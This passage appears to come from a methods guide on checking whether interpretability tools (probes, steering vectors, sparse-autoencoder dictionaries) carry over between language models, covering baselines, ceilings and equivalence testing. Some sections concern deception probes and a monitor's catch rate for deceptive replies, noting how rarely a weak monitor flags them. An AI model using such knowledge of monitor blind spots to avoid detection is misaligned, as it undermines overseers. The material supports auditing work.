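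| Scrambled map | Carry the tool through a map that pairs up directions at random | The map matches this concept in the two models |
| Wrong layer | Attach the tool to a distant layer | The tool has found the corresponding step of the computation |

For steering vectors, the equivalent of the random dictionary parts is random directions whose side effect matches the vector's. Sadeghi and Becker also compare steered answers with a second unsteered run, because some answers may change between runs even without steering.

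A shuffled-label test has to repeat every choice the researcher made with the real labels, such as picking the best of 20 layers. On 100 positive and 100 negative texts, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 20 such probes would average about 0.58 if they were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual average would be lower, but still above 0.5.

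The scrambled map is harder to build well. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, scrambled the correspondence between two dictionaries by rotating one with a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves all the angles within it. No latent then had a match above their cosine threshold of 0.7. For a transfer test, a plain rotation is too easy to beat, because it can turn a direction along which the activations vary a lot into one where they hardly vary. If the target's activations have covariance Σ and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, a fairer choice is

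M = Σ^½ Q Σ^(−½)

Applying M to the activations leaves their covariance unchanged. A transferred steering vector v becomes Mv, and a transferred probe w becomes M⁻ᵀw. The probe's scores keep the same variance but are no longer linked to the concept.

Matching a random baseline to the covariance of real activations can matter a good deal. In Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues' random decoder explained 43% of the variance with directions drawn uniformly and 57% with directions drawn using that covariance.

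### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each. They also trained three restricted versions on the same data. The first keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values. The second keeps its encoder directions random, so training sets only each latent's threshold and decoder direction. The third trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above.

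The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent. The editing score measures how well patching latent values works, as in the earlier example of moving Paris to Japan.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
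| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model wrote an explanation of each of 200 latents and then predicted from the explanation which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right about 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the one with a nearly random decoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had predictions that were right more than 70% of the time.

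Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones, because they take the best baseline separately for each metric. The nearly random decoder is the best baseline for explained variance and editing, while the fully random one is the best for probing. Their significance tests, with three runs per dictionary, favour full training in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The smaller claim, that a partly random dictionary scores close to a good one on these metrics, is well supported.

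At the other two layers, fully trained dictionaries score only 0.51–0.53 on editing and the restricted ones 0.48–0.52. The metric averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about one half. One restricted dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485. The trained dictionaries barely edit anything at these layers, so the similar scores of random ones are not evidence that random ones are good. The steering win rates that Pinto summarises have the same defect, since the native vectors hardly beat the baseline.

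The nearly random decoder probably does well because its directions can still move a long way from their random starting values. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value. Suppose ten latents with unrelated starting values each have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature f. If they fire together at strength 1, they write 6f plus a random remainder of length about 0.8 × √10 = 2.5, and the sum has a cosine of 0.92 with f. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any single latent has practically no chance of lining up with a given feature, but a group of latents can still write the feature.

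The right baseline for a transferred dictionary depends on the metric. Explanation scores and probing use only the latents' activations, which the encoder produces. A trained encoder with a random decoder is hardly handicapped on these metrics, so a random encoder is the better baseline. Splicing and editing also use the decoder, so the random decoder matters for them as well. If the transferred dictionary gets no further training, one can train these partly random baselines on the source model and carry them through the same maps. Otherwise, the baselines should train on the same target tokens as the dictionary. If a transferred dictionary beats a random one only in explained variance, that doesn't show that its individual latents survived.

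### Dictionaries on untrained networks

Another floor comes from training the dictionary as usual on a network with randomised weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the models' original weights from before training. They also took the trained models and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the token embeddings or leaving them intact. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

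A language model scored the explanations by judging whether the highlighted tokens in a text were ones on which the latent fires. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random networks overlap, and only the control is near chance. The gap between them was larger in the smaller models. Reconstruction scores for trained and random networks were also often similar. Loss recovered can't usefully compare the two, because a random network predicts so badly that splicing in a reconstruction makes no meaningful difference.

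Most latents in the random networks fire on one token or a few, while latents in later layers of the trained network fire on more kinds of token. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent fires on "trainers" and another on "papers", which makes them very easy to explain. Some of the more varied latents in the trained network still have good explanations, such as one at layer 8 that responds to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how varied a latent's tokens are, as well as how well its explanation works.

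A transfer claim needs a control with a randomised target because a map can carry token identity between almost any two networks with the same tokenizer. A probe for French might work on a target with random layers, since the words alone reveal the language. Any part of its score that remains after randomisation is not evidence that the target learned the same representation of French. Cárdenas Piepereit found a related error in a similarity index by comparing untrained models.

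### How far two native dictionaries agree

The simplest ceiling is the native tool, provided that researchers tune it as carefully as the transferred one. An undertrained native tool makes a poor transfer look nearly lossless. To compare two probes on a small test set, Sadeghi and Becker use a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test texts with replacement many times and scores both probes on each sample. Using the same texts for both removes the noise from some texts being harder for both probes.

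A native dictionary, meaning one trained on the new model itself, shows only what such training can achieve. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features with very unequal frequencies. Four designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The best recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. A transferred dictionary could therefore match a native one and still miss most of what the model represents.

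When the score is the agreement between latents, the ceiling is the agreement between two native dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. This ceiling can be low. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions. Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations.

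So the same agreement between models, say 60% of latents, can be a poor result or an excellent one.

| Native dictionaries for one model | Latents that recur with a new seed | What 60% across two models would mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small ReLU dictionaries | over 90% | Poor, since more than a third of the recurring latents are missing |
| Pythia-70M, 64 active latents | 64% | Excellent, since it is close to the limit |
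| Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | 42% | Suspicious, since two models agree better than one model does with itself |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,072 latents | 30% | Very suspicious, at twice the limit |

The GPT-2 figure comes from earlier work that Paulo and Belrose cite, and the Pythia-70M figure comes from Lim and colleagues, who required a match in two other dictionaries. The matching rules differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. In a real test, the ceiling should use the same matching rule, dictionary size, sparsity and number of training tokens as the comparison between models. Sparsity alone can change the ceiling a lot. In Pythia-70M, 56% of latents recur with 128 active latents per token, but only 3% recur with 256, partly because most latents in the 256-active dictionary hardly ever fire.

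Agreement above the ceiling usually points to a mistake, such as a looser matching rule or a shared seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect this partly explains how well an earlier study matched latents between neighbouring layers. This is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, decoder directions typically still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting values. Using a different seed for each dictionary prevents shared starting values from being mistaken for features that two models share.

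#### Latents that recur and latents that don't

A ceiling averaged over all latents hides large differences between them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they measured the share of the other dictionaries that contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. This share averaged about 75%, but 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% had a match in 5% or fewer.

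They then removed latents from the reconstruction and measured how much explained variance and next-token loss worsened. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they removed four times as many of them. Removing stable latents still did far more damage, so stable latents carry most of the signal used for reconstruction and prediction. This is a good reason to test them separately in a transfer study. Their ceiling for agreement is close to 100%, so 60% would be a clear failure, whereas a missing counterpart for an unstable latent is very weak evidence that transfer failed.

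Unstable latents aren't all noise, because as a group they span a region of activation space that recurs across seeds, even though their individual directions do not. One could therefore compare the regions these latents span in two models instead of matching individual latents. The damage test also averages over text, so it can't show that a rare latent an auditor cares about is unimportant.

Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which explanation scores often fail to do. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while the explanations could still score well. Matching latents by decoder direction can mislead, but Lim and colleagues checked that stable latents also have similar activations. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

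Few auditors can train dozens of dictionaries to find out which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues predict stability from six statistics of a single dictionary, and their test of whether this predictor transfers is a good model for reporting. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M has an AUROC of 0.772 on dictionaries for GPT-2 small. A baseline that uses only how often each latent fires scores 0.494, and a predictor trained on GPT-2's own labels scores 0.823. The transferred predictor therefore keeps 0.278/0.329, or 84%, of the gain over the baseline. If GPT-2's statistics aren't rescaled, the same predictor scores 0.414, which is worse than guessing, because one of the six statistics varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 and swamps the others. Rescaling requires no labels, and it keeps auditors from concluding that a tool doesn't transfer when only its units are wrong.

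### What the source model adds

When a tool from the source model is trained further on the target model's data, its performance on the target may come entirely from that data. The control is a tool of the same kind, trained on the same target data but using nothing from the source model. For the dictionary that Kissane and colleagues trained further on 5 million tokens from a chat model, the control would be a dictionary with random starting values, trained on the same tokens with equally careful settings. If the control performs as well, the result does not show that the original tool transferred.

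The carried dictionary and the new one should be compared at several amounts of training data to show where any advantage disappears. Suppose the carried dictionary adds 0.11 nats of loss after 5 million tokens and the new one adds 0.40, but both add 0.08 after 500 million. The source helped a lot at first but made no difference to this metric by the end. The latents should be compared at each amount too, since the carried dictionary may keep its old labels long after it has lost its lead in reconstruction.

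A classifier refitted on carried latents with 200 labelled texts from the target can be compared with a probe trained on the target's raw activations for the same texts, and with a classifier on randomly chosen latents. If the raw-activation probe does just as well, the target represents the concept, but the transfer was unnecessary.

When researchers fit a map on texts about the concept, they also need to compare the transferred vector with a native vector computed from those texts. If they fit the map by running the target model on labelled harmful and harmless requests, they can use the same activations to compute a native difference of means. The transferred vector should beat, or at least match, this native vector.

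### Separating one change from any further training

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse more requests, and an old deception probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Any further training might have caused that drop, so it doesn't show that refusal training in particular changed how the model represents deception. The control is a matched lineage trained for the same number of steps on ordinary text, like the one Gupte and colleagues used.

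If the probe scores 0.87 on the matched model, refusal training accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.10 loss. Both models need to be trained several times, since a difference of 0.02 could easily come from the random order of the data. Training for the same number of steps also doesn't ensure that both models change by the same amount, because ordinary text resembles the pretraining data and may barely change the model. A further control, such as training on unrelated instructions that change the model's predictions about as much as refusal training does, would show whether the loss comes from refusal training specifically or from the size of the change.

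### Text unlike the text that fitted the map

A map fitted on web pages will usually look good on other web pages, so testing it only there can make the tool seem to work in the target model when it may work only on that kind of text. Holding out whole kinds of text instead of random passages guards against this. A researcher might fit the map on encyclopedia articles, set thresholds and strengths on forum posts, and run the final test on chats with a model. Sadeghi and Becker apply the same principle to labelled questions in their "unknown" experiment, where they never steer a question with a direction computed from that question.

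The floor and ceiling also have to be measured again on the new text. Suppose chance is 0.50 and a carried probe scores 0.90 on articles and 0.70 on chats. If the native probe falls from 0.95 to 0.75, retention above chance drops only from 89% to 80%, and most of the decline comes from the chats being harder. If the native probe stays at 0.94, retention drops to 45%, and the transfer has failed on the text that matters.

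New text is most informative when it separates features that occurred together in the text used to fit the tool. For example, if a deception probe may be responding to formal tone, the new text would include casual lies and formal truths.

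## A complete test of functional transfer, worked through

An auditor who wants to show that a tool works in a new model should write the claim down before running anything, because each kind of claim needs its own evidence. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) separates four levels: the model gives the right answers, a variable is readable from its activations, an intervention on that variable changes the answers, and the intervention still works in a new setting. Shan's experiments use only one model, but the same separation makes sense for a tool moved from one model to another.

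| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|
| The tool detects the concept | Accuracy on new kinds of text, at the threshold in use | Using it as a monitor |
| The tool changes the behaviour | A dose-response curve at matched side effects, against the native vector and shuffled controls | Using it to steer |
| The tool has the same causal role | Detection, plus ablation and patching whose effects fall on the same prompts | Explaining the target's behaviour in the source's terms |
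| The dictionary covers the target | A search for missed features, with planted behaviours | Stating how rare a feature the search could have found |

### Cheap tests that can stop the work

The easiest test is to check, without using the tool, whether the target model shows the behavior being studied. If the target almost never refuses a request, for example, you can't measure the effect of removing a refusal feature. Shan planned interventions on Qwen2.5-7B in a task that required it to step forwards, step backwards or mirror a position in sequences of 16 numbers, letters or binary codes. The model got only 61% of 720 ordinary prompts exactly right, so Shan dropped the planned interventions and redesigned the experiment.

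The native tool comes next because it is the standard of comparison, and a weak standard is easy to match. Drug trials that compare a new drug with an established one have the same problem. If the established drug fails in a given trial, even an ineffective new drug can pass as "not inferior" to it. Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023) address this in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials*. In their design, the new drug must first beat a placebo. If the established drug then looks weak, the new drug must beat the placebo by a fixed amount, which they derive from the established drug's effect in earlier studies. An auditor with a weak native tool could likewise require the carried tool to beat a random direction by an amount fixed in advance.

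Checking whether the carried-over probe or latent responds to the concept takes one forward pass over a few dozen labelled texts. If it scores at chance, the claim of functional transfer fails, because that claim includes detection. A claim about steering alone could still be true, since a direction can steer without detecting. In Gemma, for example, the difference-of-means direction for truthfulness steers well but is almost useless as a probe.

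A low cosine similarity between the carried vector and the native one is a poor reason to stop testing. When Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment vectors into Gemma, the carried vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no closer than vectors from shuffled labels. The carried vectors still had 70–72% of the native vector's steering effect.

A good score on a quick test justifies only the claim it tests, and low added loss alone justifies none of the four claims in the table.

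If the auditor runs the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, as in Scharpenberg and Brannath's design, each test can have the full 5% error rate, with no correction for running several. The auditor can make a false claim only if the tool passes the test of the first false claim in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. But requiring a tool to pass every test makes good tools fail more often. A good tool with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests passes all four only 41% of the time.

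### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

Papers on transfer often report that a carried tool and a native one did not differ significantly. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks for evidence against that assumption. With too little data, it can miss a difference that exists.

Suppose that removing a native feature lowers a model's refusal rate by 12 points, removing the carried one lowers it by 7, and the gap between the two effects varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 28 points. With 40 prompts, the standard error is 28/√40 = 4.4 points, so the 5-point gap has a p-value of about 0.26 and would be reported as not significant. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 and the p-value is below 0.001. Collecting less data therefore makes the transfer look more successful. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and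 colleagues, 2024) criticizes replication projects that count two non-significant results as a success for the same reason, since small enough samples can virtually always produce a non-significant result.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the carried tool is worse than the native one by at least a margin, and the data have to reject it. With too few prompts the test fails, so a small sample no longer helps a tool pass. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the two-sided version, which tests separately that the difference isn't too large in either direction. It succeeds when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside bounds set in advance. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests uses a 5% significance level.

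A one-sided test is enough for a monitor, because it doesn't matter if the carried probe outperforms the native one. Claiming that the two features have the same causal role requires a two-sided test, because if removing the carried feature has twice the effect of removing the native one, the removal is probably also taking out something else. Regulators of generic drugs use two-sided bounds on a ratio, as Tomek and colleagues note, and require the interval to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

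The margin should come from what the auditor plans to do with the tool. In drug trials it is usually a fraction of the established drug's advantage over placebo, often a half or a third. Tighter margins require many more observations. For one set of assumptions, Scharpenberg and Brannath calculate that cutting the margin from half to a quarter of the established drug's advantage raises the number of patients from 797 to 2,813. For two separate groups that do not truly differ, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives about 70 observations per group to rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, and 1,713 to rule out a tenth.

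### A worked verdict

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has carried a latent for harmful requests into a new model and wants to claim that the model uses this latent when it refuses. The latent has passed the detection and steering tests. The team now measures how far the refusal rate on 400 harmful requests falls after each of three ablations.

| What the team removes | Fall in refusal rate |
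|---|---|
| Native latent | 12 points |
| Carried latent | 7 points |
| Random direction with the same side effect | 2 points |

The uncorrected retention is 7/12, or 58%. Removing anything at all causes a drop of about 2 points, so the retention above that floor is (7 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 50%.

The team set its rule for classifying transfer before the experiment. Transfer is strong if the whole 90% interval for retention lies above 80%, weak if it lies below 50%, and partial if it lies between those thresholds. If the interval crosses either threshold, the result is unresolved.

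The native latent beats the random direction by 10 points, with a standard error of 1.5, so it can serve as the benchmark for the comparison. The carried latent beats the random direction by 5 points, with a standard error of 1.3, so it has an effect of its own.

A drug trial with a new treatment, an established one and a placebo has the same structure. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, combine the three results into one quantity. Let T, R and P be the effects of the carried latent, the native latent and the random direction, and let θ be the share of the native effect that the carried latent has to keep:

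ψ = T − θR − (1 − θ)P

If ψ is above zero, the carried latent keeps more than θ. This avoids dividing by R − P, which may be close to zero. Here

ψ = 7 − 12θ − 2(1 − θ) = 5 − 10θ

For θ = 0.8 this is −3, and for θ = 0.5 it is exactly zero.

Suppose ψ varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 22 points, assumed the same for every θ to simplify the arithmetic. With 400 prompts, the standard error of its mean is 22/√400 = 1.1, and a one-sided test at 5% rejects when the mean is at least 1.645 × 1.1 = 1.8 from zero. The mean equals 1.8 when θ is 0.32 and −1.8 when θ is 0.68, so the 90% interval for retention runs from 32% to 68%.

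The result is unresolved under the preset rule because the interval crosses 50%, but the interval excludes strong transfer because its upper end is well below 80%. The team can report the interval and say that the carried latent has roughly half of the native latent's causal effect. The data don't support claiming that the carried latent can substitute for the native one, or that it keeps at least half of the effect.

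More prompts could settle whether it keeps half, but the test might need thousands. If the true retention were 60%, ψ at θ = 0.5 would be 1 point, and about 3,000 prompts would give an 80% chance of showing that ψ is above zero. If the true retention were exactly 50%, no number of prompts would settle the question.

The same 400 prompts also show whether the carried latent is a weaker copy of the native one or does something different. The team computes the prompt-by-prompt agreement between the two latents' effects and gets 0.55. For comparison, the agreement is 0.23 between a random direction and the native latent, and 0.80 between two runs of the native ablation with fresh samples of the model's replies. A faithful copy at half strength should come close to 0.80. The carried latent seems to act partly on other prompts, so the team drops the claim that the two latents have the same causal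 role and does not run the patching experiments.

If the agreement had been high, the team would also have compared these effects with the source latent's effects on the same prompts. If the target's native latent matches the carried one but neither matches the source latent, the two models handle refusal differently, and the source model's explanation of it doesn't hold in the target.

### Resampling prompts and resampling models

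The team would compute its interval with a paired bootstrap, resampling its 400 prompts several thousand times and taking the middle 90% of the resulting retentions. Each draw has to keep a prompt's three measurements together.

Related prompts also have to be resampled together. Sadeghi and Becker resample each TruthfulQA question with all of its answers, about seven per question. If the measured values for answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 6 × 0.3), or about 1.7. For activations, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* resamples whole documents instead of tokens for the same reason.

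The method matters most for small test sets. Tang and colleagues simulated trials with 30 or 60 patients in total and a nominal error rate of 5%. A common test based on the normal distribution had a median error rate of 6.5%, while a bootstrap version of the same test had 4.9%. Each patient in these trials was in only one group, so an auditor who runs every prompt through all three ablations would have to adapt Tang and colleagues' formulas.

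Resampling prompts only measures uncertainty about one pair of models. To claim that a method transfers tools in general, we also have to account for the choice of models. The pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in several of them, so we should resample models rather than pairs. The three models in Sadeghi and Becker's study are too few for this, because a bootstrap over them can produce only four different averages, one for all three models and one for each choice of two.

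Those four averages are still worth reporting. In Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness, steering retention averages 58% over all six ordered pairs. The average is 59% without Gemma, 61% without LLaMA and 53% without Qwen. For sentiment, the overall average is 75%, and the averages with one model left out range from 71% to 79%. The averages don't depend heavily on any one model, but they can't show what a fourth model would do.

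### Reporting the spread over features

An average retention of 50% could mean that every feature kept half its effect, or that half of them kept all of it and the rest kept none. Only in the second case could an auditor use some features at full strength, and the auditor would need to know which ones. The report should therefore give the share of features in each preset category next to the mean.

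Measurement noise exaggerates the spread. If 100 features all had a true retention of 50% and a standard error of 11 points, their measured values would mostly fall between about 28% and 72%. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured values corrects for this. With a measured standard deviation of 30 points, the corrected standard deviation is √(30² − 11²), or 28 points, so nearly all of that spread would be real.

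Testing many features also lets some useless ones pass by chance, about five in 100 at the 5% level. To guard against this, Shan corrected the p-values for all 36 candidates, including those that never reached the intervention stage, and required each candidate to pass in two separate sets of data. Five passed in the first set and three in the second, but only one passed in both, so using the first set alone would have meant reporting four successes that the full procedure did not support.

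The result for the surviving candidate also depends heavily on the choice of floor. Shan took the difference between the model's internal states for "previous" and "next" on a number and added it to the state for a letter, to see whether the answer moved from the next letter to the previous one. This moved the answer 55% of the way. Random vectors of the same length moved it about 3%, but the difference for a wrong operation moved it 29%. The effect is therefore 52 points above the random floor but only 27 above the wrong-operation floor. A team that uses only the random floor could credit a feature with the whole effect when half of it belongs to related features.

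### When a fair rule leaves most cases undecided

Sadeghi and Becker fixed their thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 in advance, and the rule left nine of their twelve cases inconclusive. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.6 after seeing the data would have classified seven of the nine as shared for both uses. It would also have made the rule worthless as a test, because thresholds chosen to fit the results can always produce a clear verdict.

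This classification uses point estimates, and using confidence intervals would leave even fewer cases decided. Assuming a standard error of 0.05 for every steering ratio, the 90% interval would extend about 0.08 to each side. The intervals around 0.81 and 0.44, which counted as strong and weak, would then cross their thresholds, and only the 0.93 for sentiment from LLaMA to Qwen would be clearly strong.

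"Inconclusive" also puts two different results in one category. Under the same assumption, a ratio of 0.65 has an interval from 0.57 to 0.73, which establishes partial transfer. A ratio of 0.53 has an interval from 0.45 to 0.61, and more data might move it into either category. Lakens recognises "undetermined" as a proper study outcome, separate from equivalence. An auditor can report partial transfer separately from unresolved cases without losing rigour, and doing so shows readers which experiments are worth extending.

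### The case for a lighter standard

Many users of transferred tools need much less than this. If a transferred probe only flags items for people to read, it doesn't matter whether the later layers use the probed direction. If a transferred dictionary is only a starting point for training, its weights will change anyway, and a poor one will at worst waste some compute. Ablation and patching could reject tools that would have worked well for either purpose.

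This is right about the evidence for those uses, and the table at the start of this section allows for it. Problems arise when people conclude more from the tool than its test supports. An auditor can easily check a flag by reading the flagged reply, but can't easily check what the absence of flags means. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of deceptive replies and a model produces three of them in a week. The chance that the monitor flags none of them is 0.7³, or 34%. An auditor who treats a week without flags as evidence of honesty is claiming that the monitor misses few deceptive replies, and needs a measured catch rate on deceptive replies from the target model to support that claim.

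An alarm should also beat the simplest alternative. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to decide which questions to steer towards "I don't know". Their rule required this gate to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on answers the model was unsure of, with at most half the loss of correct answers. The probe passed only in Qwen, while a gate based only on the uncertainty in the first token of the model's answer passed only in LLaMA. In Gemma, 4 of 644 correct answers were lost with the probe and 5 without it, which is too few to judge. These were native probes, so a carried one is unlikely to do better.

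If an auditor starts training from an existing dictionary and keeps using its old labels afterward, the dictionary becomes a detection tool, and each label still in use needs a detection test.

A harder objection is that the complete test needs a native tool for every feature, and an auditor who has built all the native tools no longer needs the carried ones. The way out is to build native tools for a random sample of features and test only those. If all n sampled features pass, the share of failures in the whole dictionary is, with 95% confidence, at most

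1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 14% for a sample of 20 and 5% for a sample of 60. Searches for missed features can use the same formula. A team that finds all 20 planted behaviours can rule out a miss rate above 14% for behaviours like the planted ones.

The bound applies to features in general, so it is weak evidence about any particular latent. A dictionary with up to 5% of its labels wrong may be good enough for exploring a new model. But if an auditor intends to rely on the deception latent, that latent needs its own native comparison, regardless of the result on the sample.
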